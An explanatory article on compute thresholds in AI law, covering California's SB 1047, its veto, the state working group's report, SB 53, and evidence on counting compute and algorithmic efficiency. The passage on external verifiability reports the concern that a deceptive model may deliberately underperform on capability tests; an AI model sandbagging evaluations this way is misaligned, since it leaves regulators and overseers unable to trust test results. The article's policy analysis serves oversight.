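# The California frontier AI working group on compute thresholds, and what SB 53 took from it

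## What is a compute threshold, and why did California ask experts about it?

A compute threshold is a legal rule that places extra duties on the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model if training the model took more than a fixed amount of computation. The United States federal government and the European Union both adopted such rules for the most powerful AI models. In 2024 the California Legislature passed its own bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, in part because of how it chose the models it covered. He then asked three senior academics and policy experts to help the state find a better approach. Their report, published in June 2025, advised against using training compute alone to decide who is covered. That September Newsom signed a new law, SB 53, which the California Governor's Office (2025) presented as building on the report's recommendations. SB 53 still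 includes a compute threshold in its definition of a frontier model.

### Training compute, foundation models, thresholds

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it, often billions of them, until its outputs fit the data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. Training compute is easy to confuse with hardware speed, which engineers measure in operations per second.

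These totals are easier to picture as running time on a large computing cluster. SB 1047 also had rules for such clusters, and it set the threshold at a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster exactly that fast, running at full capacity, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations and a little over one day to perform 10^25. Real training runs of that size would take longer on such a machine, because real clusters run below their theoretical maximum.

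The models at issue are foundation models, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes as general-purpose technologies that take a great deal of data and compute to produce and can then power many different applications. One foundation model might power a chatbot, a coding assistant and a tool for summarising legal documents. European law calls these "general-purpose AI models". The report uses "frontier models" to mean the most capable foundation models, and its examples from March 2025 include Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. SB 53 instead defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a model can be a frontier model in the report but not in the statute.

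Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity of interest, such as training compute in FLOP, with a value, such as 10^26. Those who exceed the value get more regulatory scrutiny than those who do not. Thresholds are common in American law. A business with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue falls below the enterprise coverage threshold of the Fair Labor Standards Act and is exempt from its recordkeeping duties. A bank with $250 billion or more in consolidated assets counts as "systemically important" under the Dodd-Frank Act, and the Federal Reserve watches it more closely. Both thresholds are meant to keep regulation proportionate, sparing small actors burdens they could not carry and letting regulators focus where it matters more.

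The definition leaves open how much extra scrutiny follows, so it covers both a rule that only prompts a regulator to take a second look and one that triggers a full set of legal duties. The report's suggestion that compute may work best as a low-cost initial filter depends on this flexibility. The definition also creates a sharp cutoff, although most risks rise gradually. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations and one trained with 10.1 × 10^25 would fall on opposite sides of a 10^26 line, though no one would expect them to differ much in what they can do. Bommasani and colleagues accept this as a necessary drawback of any workable rule.

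By January 2025, they found, thresholds written specifically for AI rested mainly on training compute. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, though the federal government has since rescinded the order. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP, and by default European regulators treat a model above it as posing "systemic risk". A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore have exceeded the EU threshold but not the American one.

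### How SB 1047 chose its models

California's first attempt came from Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Both houses had passed it by the end of August. The bill's duties applied to developers of "covered models", so the definition of that term determined which developers had to comply. Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down fully, and write and follow a safety and security protocol. From 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage.

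Under the final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a covered model is one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. While the bill was still moving, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) pointed out that its compute threshold matched the one in Biden's executive order. Bommasani and colleagues mention only the cost requirement, writing that SB 1047 "used the monetary cost of training, setting the threshold at $100 million", and present it as an alternative to the compute thresholds in the executive order and the AI Act.

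The shorthand need not have been meant to mislead, since the bill's supporters used it too. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that June, sets out the joined test correctly in its summary of the bill, but its opening pages mention only models that cost over $100 million to train. The committee had reason to stress the cost, because business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill and it wanted to show that the requirements were "not onerous". It pointed out that the $100 million figure was written into the definition and that only the Legislature could change it.

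At one dollar per 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations cost $100 million. The bill measured cost at the average market price of cloud computing when training started, as the developer reasonably assessed it. If that price was above a dollar per 10^18 operations, any run over the compute threshold would also have cost more than $100 million, so compute alone would have determined whether the bill covered it. Below a dollar, cost would have determined it. At fifty cents, for example, a developer could have used up to 2 × 10^26 operations without being covered. Falling prices would thus have raised the effective compute threshold without an amendment, and the $100 million was itself set to rise with inflation from 2026. The report's description leaves out the compute half of the test, though it becomes more accurate as computing gets cheaper.

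The bill applied a similar test to models modified by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on additional data. A developer who fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The version of 3 July 2024 had only the compute condition for fine-tuning. The California Legislature added the cost condition before the bill reached the governor.

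The drafters also expected the numbers to become outdated. From January 2027, a state body called the Government Operations Agency was to set the compute figures by regulation and review them every year. If it failed to act, the original figures would stay in force. The agency could not change the cost floor, which matters for judging the veto.

### What Newsom objected to

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) framed the key question as whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model, or on the system's actual risks regardless of those factors. He thought the bill used the wrong basis and covered both too much and too little.

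He argued that the bill would miss dangerous models. By covering only the largest and most expensive ones, it could give the public a "false sense of security", since "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also argued that it would catch harmless uses, because it ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them.

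The complaint about smaller models is the stronger of the two. Newsom gave no example, and the word "may" makes it a prediction, but the bill's structure supports him on one point. The Government Operations Agency could have lowered the compute threshold to any level, and the bill would still not have covered a model that cost less than $100 million to train, unless someone had made it by fine-tuning a covered model at a cost of more than $10 million. If a cheap model trained from scratch had turned out to be dangerous, the Legislature would have had to pass a new law to cover it.

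The complaint about basic functions is partly fair, because a very large model used only to tidy up emails would have needed a safety protocol, a shutdown capability and a yearly audit. But the ban on release depended on risk rather than size, and applied where there was an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Newsom also said the bill ignored critical decisions and sensitive data, which involve other kinds of harm, such as an unfair hiring decision or a breach of privacy. Part of the disagreement over scope was therefore about which harms the law was for, and no choice of threshold could have settled that.

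He also wrote that any framework must keep pace with the technology. He was somewhat unfair to the bill on this point, because his message omits the yearly updates that the Government Operations Agency would have made.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wanted safety protocols, and he said a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. But he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning an evidence-based study of what these systems can do and where they are heading.

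### The working group

He commissioned that study on the same day. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) named the people who would help lead it: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford and co-director of its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a policy research institute; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of the College of Computing, Data Science, and Society at the University of California, Berkeley. They were to help the state develop "workable guardrails", starting from an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models and their risks. The wording of the second phrase comes almost directly from the veto message. Neither document called for a ruling on compute thresholds, but the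 veto message showed that the governor considered the choice between size and risk open, and which way he leaned.

The three became co-leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Their *Update from the Co-Leads* (December 2024) scheduled a draft for the first quarter of 2025, a comment period, and a final report by the summer, and they kept to that schedule. A larger team did most of the drafting under two lead writers, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, with contributors mainly from Stanford and Berkeley. All of them took part as individual scholars and did not speak for their institutions.

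The draft came out on 18 March 2025. The California Governor's Office's *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025) invited academics, experts and other interested parties to comment, and more than 60 submissions arrived. Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of them. That is a reasonable spread, though it is little guide to what the wider public thought. Opinion on compute thresholds was divided, and the final version was more critical of relying on compute alone than the draft.

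That version appeared on 17 June 2025, while Congress was considering a spending bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The California Governor's Office used the report's release to attack the moratorium in *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025). The report is much more restrained. Bommasani and colleagues state that it "does not argue for or against any particular piece of legislation or regulation", and they offer principles for officials who might draft new rules. They mention SB 1047 as a past proposal without defending or condemning it, and they take no position on SB 53, which was still before the Legislature when they published.

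The report's eighth and last principle addresses the question that had helped to defeat SB 1047. It says that thresholds should fit the goals of the policy they serve, and that lawmakers should be able to replace the metric as well as update the number. The reasoning takes up about four pages near the end of the report, in a chapter on "scoping", the report's term for deciding which entities a policy covers.

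## What kinds of threshold did the report compare, and by what tests?

Lawmakers care most about the harm a model will do, but they cannot measure that in advance, so they have to base a threshold on something they can measure. Bommasani and colleagues describe this as a pragmatic compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what officials can measure. They sort the possible thresholds into four families and advise lawmakers to choose among them according to the law's purpose. They also propose three practical tests, which often favour a different family from the one that best fits that purpose.

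### Four families of threshold

Rishi Bommasani drew up an early version of the list in November 2023, in a post for Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2023). Regulators can look at the company that makes a product, what went into making it, what the finished product is like, or what happens once people use it. For foundation models, this gives four families of threshold: properties of the developer, cost, properties of the model, and impact. Bommasani and colleagues pair each with a rule from another area of law.

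The report's example of a developer property is headcount. American workplace safety rules partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping logs of work-related injuries and illnesses. An AI law could likewise exempt small companies that lack the staff to comply.

Training compute is a cost threshold, as are money, data and energy. The comparison for this group is the Clean Air Act, which requires a permit for facilities that emit, or could emit, more than a set amount of a regulated pollutant. The limit is 100 tons a year for listed categories such as chemical plants and 250 tons for all others. The analogy is loose because pollution is itself harmful and computation is not. But a rule based on potential emissions can apply before a plant emits anything, much as a developer can estimate compute before training. An AI law could also set different thresholds for different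 kinds of model, as the Act does for different kinds of plant.

A threshold on the model itself might use its score on a benchmark, a standardised test. A benchmark that measures how well models find software vulnerabilities could pick out those that might help with cyberattacks. Similarly, the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act relies on laboratory tests to limit lead to 100 parts per million in any accessible part of a product for children aged 12 or under. Both approaches test the finished product, but AI researchers lack the kind of agreement on measuring dangerous capabilities that chemists have on measuring lead.

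The obvious measure of impact is the number of users. The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU. Bommasani and colleagues add that the kind of use also matters. A model that helps decide who gets a job, a home or medical care could greatly affect people's lives even if it has few users.

Both parts of SB 1047's test, 10^26 operations and $100 million, were cost thresholds, which helps explain why even together they could not cover the cheap but dangerous models that worried Newsom.

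### Matching the threshold to the purpose

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that, by default, lawmakers choose the kind of threshold that fits the law's purpose. For a law meant to encourage start-ups, an exemption based on headcount or revenue may be appropriate. A law meant to discourage misuse of a dual-use capability, one with both harmless and harmful uses, could sort developers by how their models perform on tests of that capability. If the concern is large-scale disruption or harm from widespread adoption of a technology, the threshold should measure impact.

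None of these three examples leads to a threshold based on training compute. The only purpose they link directly to cost is competition, since a regulator worried about barriers to entry might focus on models that take a lot of capital to build. In a safety law, compute can only be a proxy, and Bommasani and colleagues observe that policymakers have already used it as a proxy for some combination of greater capabilities, more risk of misuse and more harm after release. Under their default rule, a compute threshold is therefore justified only if it is more practical than the measures that fit the purpose better.

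California's earlier bill, SB 1047, aimed to prevent mass casualties and attacks on infrastructure, so under this rule its drafters should have looked first at tests of dangerous capabilities. Newsom's concerns about critical decisions and sensitive data have more to do with how people use a model, so the rule would favor measures of impact for those.

The rule is harder to apply when one law has several purposes. Suppose a ten-person start-up trains a model that does very well on a test of cyberattack skills. A law meant to protect start-ups would exempt the company, but one meant to discourage misuse would cover it. Bommasani and colleagues do not rank the purposes, so a legislature with both would have to choose between them or divide the duties, for example by requiring security measures from every developer of such a model but detailed paperwork only from those with enough staff.

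### Three practical tests

Determination time is when a developer or regulator can first know the quantity. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer may estimate training compute before training starts, because it needs the figure for its own budget. Evaluation results are available only once the model exists, and downstream impact can be known only after release. A developer who knows early that the law will apply has time to prepare, and some duties become very hard to impose if the trigger comes too late.

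A law could require developers to screen their training data once a model had ten million users. A company might gather the data in January, train the model in the spring, release it in the summer and reach ten million users the following winter. By then it could comply only by training the model again. To avoid that, it would have to screen the data before it knew whether anyone would use the model. In practice the duty would fall on every developer who hoped to be popular, which defeats the point of having a threshold.

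The problem affects only duties that apply before a threshold can be measured. SB 1047 needed an early trigger because some of its duties applied before training began. A law can still use a late trigger for work that begins late, such as reporting incidents or monitoring misuse. Stanford CRFM also suggested a buffer period between crossing an impact threshold and having to comply, which would help companies prepare but would come too late for duties that apply during training. Forecasts might partly solve this, and Bommasani and colleagues accept that developers can sometimes estimate quantities in advance. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, doubt that this works yet for capabilities, since forecasters disagree widely about what a model will be able to do.

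Measurability covers how hard a quantity is to measure and whether people agree on the method. Bommasani and colleagues warn that without agreement, implementation of a law may stall while the parties argue over details. For mathematical ability, Heim and Koessler list three competing benchmarks, so a developer and a regulator could test the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed a legal threshold. Compute is easier to measure, though people still dispute what to include. For example, the recitals of the EU AI Act count the computation used for fine-tuning, while Heim and Koessler would leave it out.

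A quantity is externally verifiable if someone other than the developer can check it. Bommasani and colleagues first give compute as an example of a quantity that is hard to verify, because outsiders may be able to reproduce the results of a risk evaluation, whereas checking training compute may require monitoring the developer's computing resources. Later, in their advice on cost-level thresholds, they list verifiability among the strengths of compute, because companies that operate or monitor computing facilities may be able to confirm the figure. These statements can both be true, since a cloud provider can see how much computation a customer has bought but a journalist or a university researcher cannot. If the developer owns the data centre, however, the operator is the developer itself, so its confirmation would not be external.

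Heim and Koessler reverse the report's comparison. They argue that capabilities are much harder to verify than compute, because an outside body needs more information and may have to run the evaluations itself, and regulators may lack the expertise. They also warn of "sandbagging", in which a company, or a deceptive model, deliberately does badly on a test. An outside laboratory can show that a model is able to carry out a dangerous task by getting it to do so, but if the model fails, the laboratory may not have found the right way to ask. Heim and Koessler have the better argument about failed tests, and a capability threshold depends on trusting those too, since they excuse a developer from the heavier duties.

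The table compares the four families on the three tests. "R" marks a judgement by Bommasani and colleagues, and "I" marks an inference. Their list of tests gives no example for measurability, so the "R" entries in that column come from their later advice about each family.

| Family and example | Determination time | Measurability | External verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: headcount | Before training (I) | Good, since employers already count staff for other laws (I) | Fairly good for a state that can inspect payroll or tax records (I) |
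| Cost: training compute | Before training, as an estimate (R) | Good, since fairly authoritative methods exist (R) | Mixed: possible for those who run or monitor computing facilities, difficult for others (R) |
| Model: risk evaluation results | After development (R) | Weak, since it is unclear which evaluations deserve trust (R) | Fairly good, since outsiders may be able to reproduce results (R); Heim and Koessler disagree |
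| Impact: number of users | After release (R) | Weak, since developers may not have the figures, especially for open models (R) | Weak, since outsiders have no established way to track use (I) |

The inference about checking user numbers is based on Stanford CRFM's 2023 observation that no system existed for tracking the downstream use of foundation models.

Evaluation results and impact fit the aims of a safety law best, but they are available last and are the hardest to measure. Compute is known early and is easier to measure, but it is less directly connected to harm. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that no single metric is enough, and they point to the EU AI Act as a more flexible model because it relies on compute by default and lets the regulator consider other measures. The measures listed in the report, none of which is a property of the developer, include the size of the data set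 and the energy used in training (costs), benchmark results (properties of the model), and the number of business users (impact).

### Letting firms decide for themselves: New York's hiring law

Bommasani and colleagues cite a study of New York City's Local Law 144 to show why outside checks matter. The law, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers who use certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotion. An independent auditor must check the tool for race and gender bias each year, and the employer must publish the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

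The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer uses the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same tool and honestly reach different answers about whether the law covers them. According to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, the scope changed late in drafting, and the original version would have covered most such tools.

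In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) examined how many employers were following the law. They recruited 155 students at Cornell University and trained them to search for audits and notices as a job seeker would. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students investigated 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each and searching company websites, LinkedIn and the jobs site Indeed. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed employers in case the search had missed anything.

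They found audit reports for 18 of the 391 employers (about 5%) and notices for 13 (about 3%). The rates were similar among the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City at the time, with 14 audit reports and 12 notices. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both. Of the 26 that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Wright and colleagues warn against reading these figures as showing that about 95% of employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have paid for an audit and kept the result private. They use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public lacks the information to say whether a firm has broken the rule. The 5% is not a compliance rate either, because no one knows how many of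 the 391 employers the law covered.

The sample came mainly from employers who hire Cornell graduates, and the students did not submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants. Even a better sample could not have solved the main problem, because the missing information was inside the companies.

The published audits also looked unusually favourable. Auditors compare the rates at which a tool selects members of different groups, and a common American rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below it. Yet in a companion study, people who worked in auditing said that many tools on the market fail that test, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then withheld it. A published bad result can be used as evidence in a lawsuit against the employer, which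 could cost far more than the city's fines. Wright and colleagues say their data cannot prove that firms held back bad audits. If they did, the law was least likely to expose the tools that failed the test.

Later evidence from the regulator's side supports their concern. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective". 100 Percent Bronx (2025), a local blog that reprinted the Comptroller's announcement, adds that the city agency had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. The students had much the same difficulty.

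Bommasani and colleagues cite the study as a warning that a policy may fail if the regulated firm alone decides whether it is covered. The warning is fair, though the study shows that outsiders could not detect evasion, not that evasion was common. Compute thresholds are less exposed to this problem, because a developer cannot change the number of operations by describing its decision-making differently. Outsiders can also make rough estimates. Stanford CRFM puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fifth of the 10^26 threshold, so even a crude estimate would show that it falls below the line. But if a model were estimated at 9 × 10^25 and its developer filed nothing, the public could not tell whether the developer had stayed below the line or ignored the law.

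Wright and colleagues recommend tying coverage to what the system is for. Their proposal would cover any tool that turns information about applicants into a score or ranking, however the employer claimed to use it. That would take away most of the employer's discretion. It would also cover some tools that have little influence on hiring, which seems acceptable for a rule that outsiders can check.

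### Why headcount is a poor guide

Headcount does better on the three practical tests than anything else in the table. Bommasani and colleagues nonetheless call generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape", because they pick out the wrong companies. They point out that a small firm, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build a very influential and possibly risky model. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also look small by conventional measures such as the number of employees. A huge company in another industry could exceed the threshold while only experimenting with AI, because its headcount includes employees who don't work on AI.

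For a safety law, the more serious objection is that such thresholds miss important developers. A car manufacturer with 100,000 employees and a small AI team would face pointless paperwork, but a law could avoid this by also requiring that the company had trained a foundation model of a certain size. That second condition would not bring in a small developer of a dangerous model, because the developer would still fall below the headcount threshold. To cover it, lawmakers would need a separate criterion that a company could meet regardless of headcount.

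The argument against using developer properties also depends on how large the leading developers are. In 2023 Stanford CRFM wanted to "firmly reject" such properties, noting that the most influential models often came from new start-ups, though these were raising money quickly. The 2025 wording is milder. The argument will weaken if the leading developers become large companies by every ordinary measure, though DeepSeek would remain a good counterexample for as long as small newcomers could catch up.

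The report's caution about company size is in some tension with its own default rule, which suggests headcount or revenue for a law meant to protect start-ups. The two are compatible if lawmakers use company size to decide who can bear a burden and something else to decide whose models deserve attention. SB 53 does roughly this, since its revenue test applies only to developers already above its compute threshold. The caution also concerns "customary" measures that don't reflect how the AI industry works. A more specific measure, such as a company's total spending on AI research, would avoid the complaint about car manufacturers, though Bommasani and colleagues do not discuss it.

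## Why did the report reject training compute as the only test?

Bommasani and colleagues write in a heading, "Cost-level thresholds such as training compute should not be used alone." They think compute may still be the most attractive of the cost measures, because dollar costs and data set sizes are harder to compare between developers. They also note that fairly authoritative methods exist for counting it, that a developer can estimate it before training, and that companies that run or monitor the computers may be able to confirm the figure. But they list five weaknesses, and better counting would not fix most of them, because they concern the link between the number of operations and the danger of the model.

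Sara Hooker, who then headed Cohere For AI, a research group at the language model company Cohere, had published versions of all five a year earlier. Her essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), called thresholds in their existing form "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". When she wrote, no model in use exceeded the 10^26 line in President Biden's executive order, so the line rested on a belief about models that nobody had yet released. She also objected that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. Cohere had an interest in the question and turned the essay into a primer for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*. Some of her evidence is now out of date, but the part about computation after training looks stronger than it did in 2024.

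### Counting the operations

Most of the computation behind a language model has traditionally gone into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. A developer can estimate the computation used in pre-training as 6 × parameters × tokens, where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer uses about two of these, a multiplication and an addition, to run the text forward through the model and get a prediction. It uses about four more to work backwards and find how each parameter contributed to the error.

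Training a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) on 15 trillion tokens of text (1.5 × 10^13) takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and about 11% more would bring it to 10^26. The developer chooses both the parameter count and the amount of text before training starts, so it can estimate the compute in advance.

This form of the formula assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter on every token. Many recent models are sparse. Their parameters are divided into groups called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, so the developer counts only the active parameters. A trillion-parameter model that used 30 billion parameters per token would need 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP for the same text, about 3% as much as the dense model. This case is realistic. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a forum discussion, includes an informal estimate that pre-training Kimi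 K2, a model with 30 billion active parameters, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP on 15 trillion tokens.

A developer can also estimate training compute more crudely, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran and by each chip's peak speed. The 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, accepts both methods, but they can give quite different answers. Suppose the trillion-parameter run used 26,000 chips for 100 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. The hardware method gives about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the formula gives 9 × 10^25, which puts the same run on opposite sides of the 10^26 line. The gap arises because chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data, and in this example they reach only 40% of their peak speed. The Forum considers the formula more precise and often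 preferable, and suggests the hardware method for a first look.

A developer also has to decide what to include in the total. The Forum recommends counting every operation equally, whether the chip uses high or low numerical precision. It would exclude calculations repeated only to save memory and versions of the model that the developer discards. It would count separately trained models individually, even when they work together in one product. It accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. These conventions are sensible, but most of them lower the count, and the Forum represents companies that a threshold would bind.

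Leaving out discarded versions greatly changes the estimate of the compute used to develop a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports in *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than to training runs or answering users. Hooker disputes counting combined models separately. She points out that groups of models averaged together usually outperform a single model, so a count for one of them may understate the risk of the whole. She also complained that the laws did not say how to treat such cases and that developers could exploit the gaps.

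How much the method of counting compute matters depends on how close a developer is to the threshold. In comments sent to the working group, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI argue that developers' training compute usually differs by orders of magnitude, so most will know whether a law covers them. That seems right for a company at 10^24 or 10^27 operations, but a developer at 9 × 10^25 would need the statute or a regulator to settle how compute is counted.

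### Some kinds of model need far less compute

The first weakness the report lists is that models of different modalities (kinds of data) currently use vastly different amounts of compute. The formula suggests why, since a model that needs fewer parameters or less training data takes fewer operations to train. Using data from Epoch AI, Hooker found that notable models for images, vision and biology tended to need much less compute than language models. Models that write code also typically need less than general ones, while models that cover many languages need more because the languages share the same parameters. A single threshold may therefore regulate a model that serves fifty languages more heavily than an equally able model that serves one.

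The safety concern is a specialised model that could help someone design a pathogen despite using hundreds of times less training compute than the general threshold. Biden's executive order tried to address this by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as protein sequences. Hooker reported that one such model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded the biological threshold by a factor of six. She did not think that it, or the models just below that threshold, posed a decidedly different risk from earlier models, so she doubted that the government had found the right number.

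She also noted that a developer could easily avoid the rule by keeping biological data below half of the training material. The model would then face only the general threshold of 10^26, which is a thousand times higher. Some models already had biological abilities without being trained mainly on biological data, and she gave Galactica-120B as an example. Setting a threshold for each modality therefore gives regulators more numbers to maintain and lets developers dispute which threshold applies.

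This evidence supports Newsom's complaint, in his veto of SB 1047, that smaller specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones. It is weaker evidence against a threshold that covers only foundation models, because general-purpose language models resemble one another much more than they resemble a protein model. Such a threshold leaves out specialised models, so a legislature worried about them needs another rule.

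### A fixed line ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, by cleaning the data, changing the design of the network and improving the training procedure. The report warns that thresholds may need "very frequent" updating for this reason. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, then after two years a developer can match a run of 10^26 operations with a ninth of the compute, or about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. If it falls sixfold each year, the developer needs only about 2.8 × 10^24.

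The sixfold rate is the central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Benchmarks wear out quickly as models master them, so the researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F in a simple way:

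C = k × log F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Comparing models within a family, which a single developer trained by the same recipe at different sizes, isolates k. Three families, all from Meta, had enough data, and their average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 each year.

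The estimate is very sensitive to k. When k is low, meaning extra compute adds little capability, the model attributes most of the observed progress to better algorithms, and the estimated saving rises sharply. The Llama 2 family's k of 0.20 implies a fourfold yearly saving, while the Llama 3.1 family's 0.12 implies a twentyfold one. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it, and they give an overall range of 1 to 50 times a year. Later work has not narrowed this much. *The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites published estimates from 3 to 60 times a year.

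The table shows what these rates would do to a line at 10^26, measured by the compute that would buy the same capability later.

| Yearly saving in compute | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (lowest in Ho and colleagues) | 10^26 | 10^26 | Never |
| 3× (lowest in *The Closing Window*) | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6× (central estimate in Ho and colleagues) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
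| 60× (highest in *The Closing Window*) | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

To keep a compute threshold tied to one level of capability, a legislature might have to divide it by ten as often as every seven months, or never lower it. Such a wide range is a poor basis for either a fixed threshold in a statute or a fixed schedule of cuts.

A recent study suggests that better algorithms save small developers less compute. An influential earlier estimate held that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) tried to reproduce that total by removing innovations from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimate from other studies that the rest would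 add less than another tenfold. The combined gain is under 100 times, or at most about 1.5 times a year.

They think the missing gains appear only at larger scales. The main example is the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, which almost all current language models use. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest standard of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. If this pattern holds, better algorithms have helped companies with large computing budgets most.

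The most alarming version of the ageing argument comes from *The Closing Window*, which warns that governance based on compute would become unworkable if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip. The results from Gundlach and colleagues are a reason not to predict this just by extending the frontier trend down to small training runs. They are less reassuring about a fall in required compute from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, because a run of 10^25 is still enormous. The researchers tested models with at most 29 million parameters, so their conclusions about the frontier are also extrapolations.

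Hooker's evidence on this point was a public leaderboard of open models. Over two years, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to about 77%, and Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters easily beat Falcon with 180 billion. These 2024 comparisons do not show that compute is unimportant among models of the same date. Parameter count alone does not determine training compute, because by the formula above, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes as many operations as one with 40 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens. The small winners were also often newer than the large losers, so the comparisons mostly illustrate progress over time.

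A fixed threshold also comes to cover too many models, since more cross it each year as leading developers increase their spending. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects a median of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 165 above 10^25. Raising the threshold would cover fewer models, but it would also miss more of the cheap, capable ones that efficiency makes possible. Arnold and Bernardo foresaw this combination of errors and called it "truly unfortunate, but entirely plausible". Changing the threshold cannot correct both errors at once, which is a good reason for the report's advice that lawmakers should be able to replace the metric too.

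Hooker preferred a threshold that adjusts automatically. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5 to 10 percent. The number of models under scrutiny would then stay predictable, and nobody would have to guess next year's cutoff. But her proposal would lose the early warning that made compute attractive, because a developer could not know before training where its model would rank against everyone else's releases.

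### Compute does not reflect release or adoption

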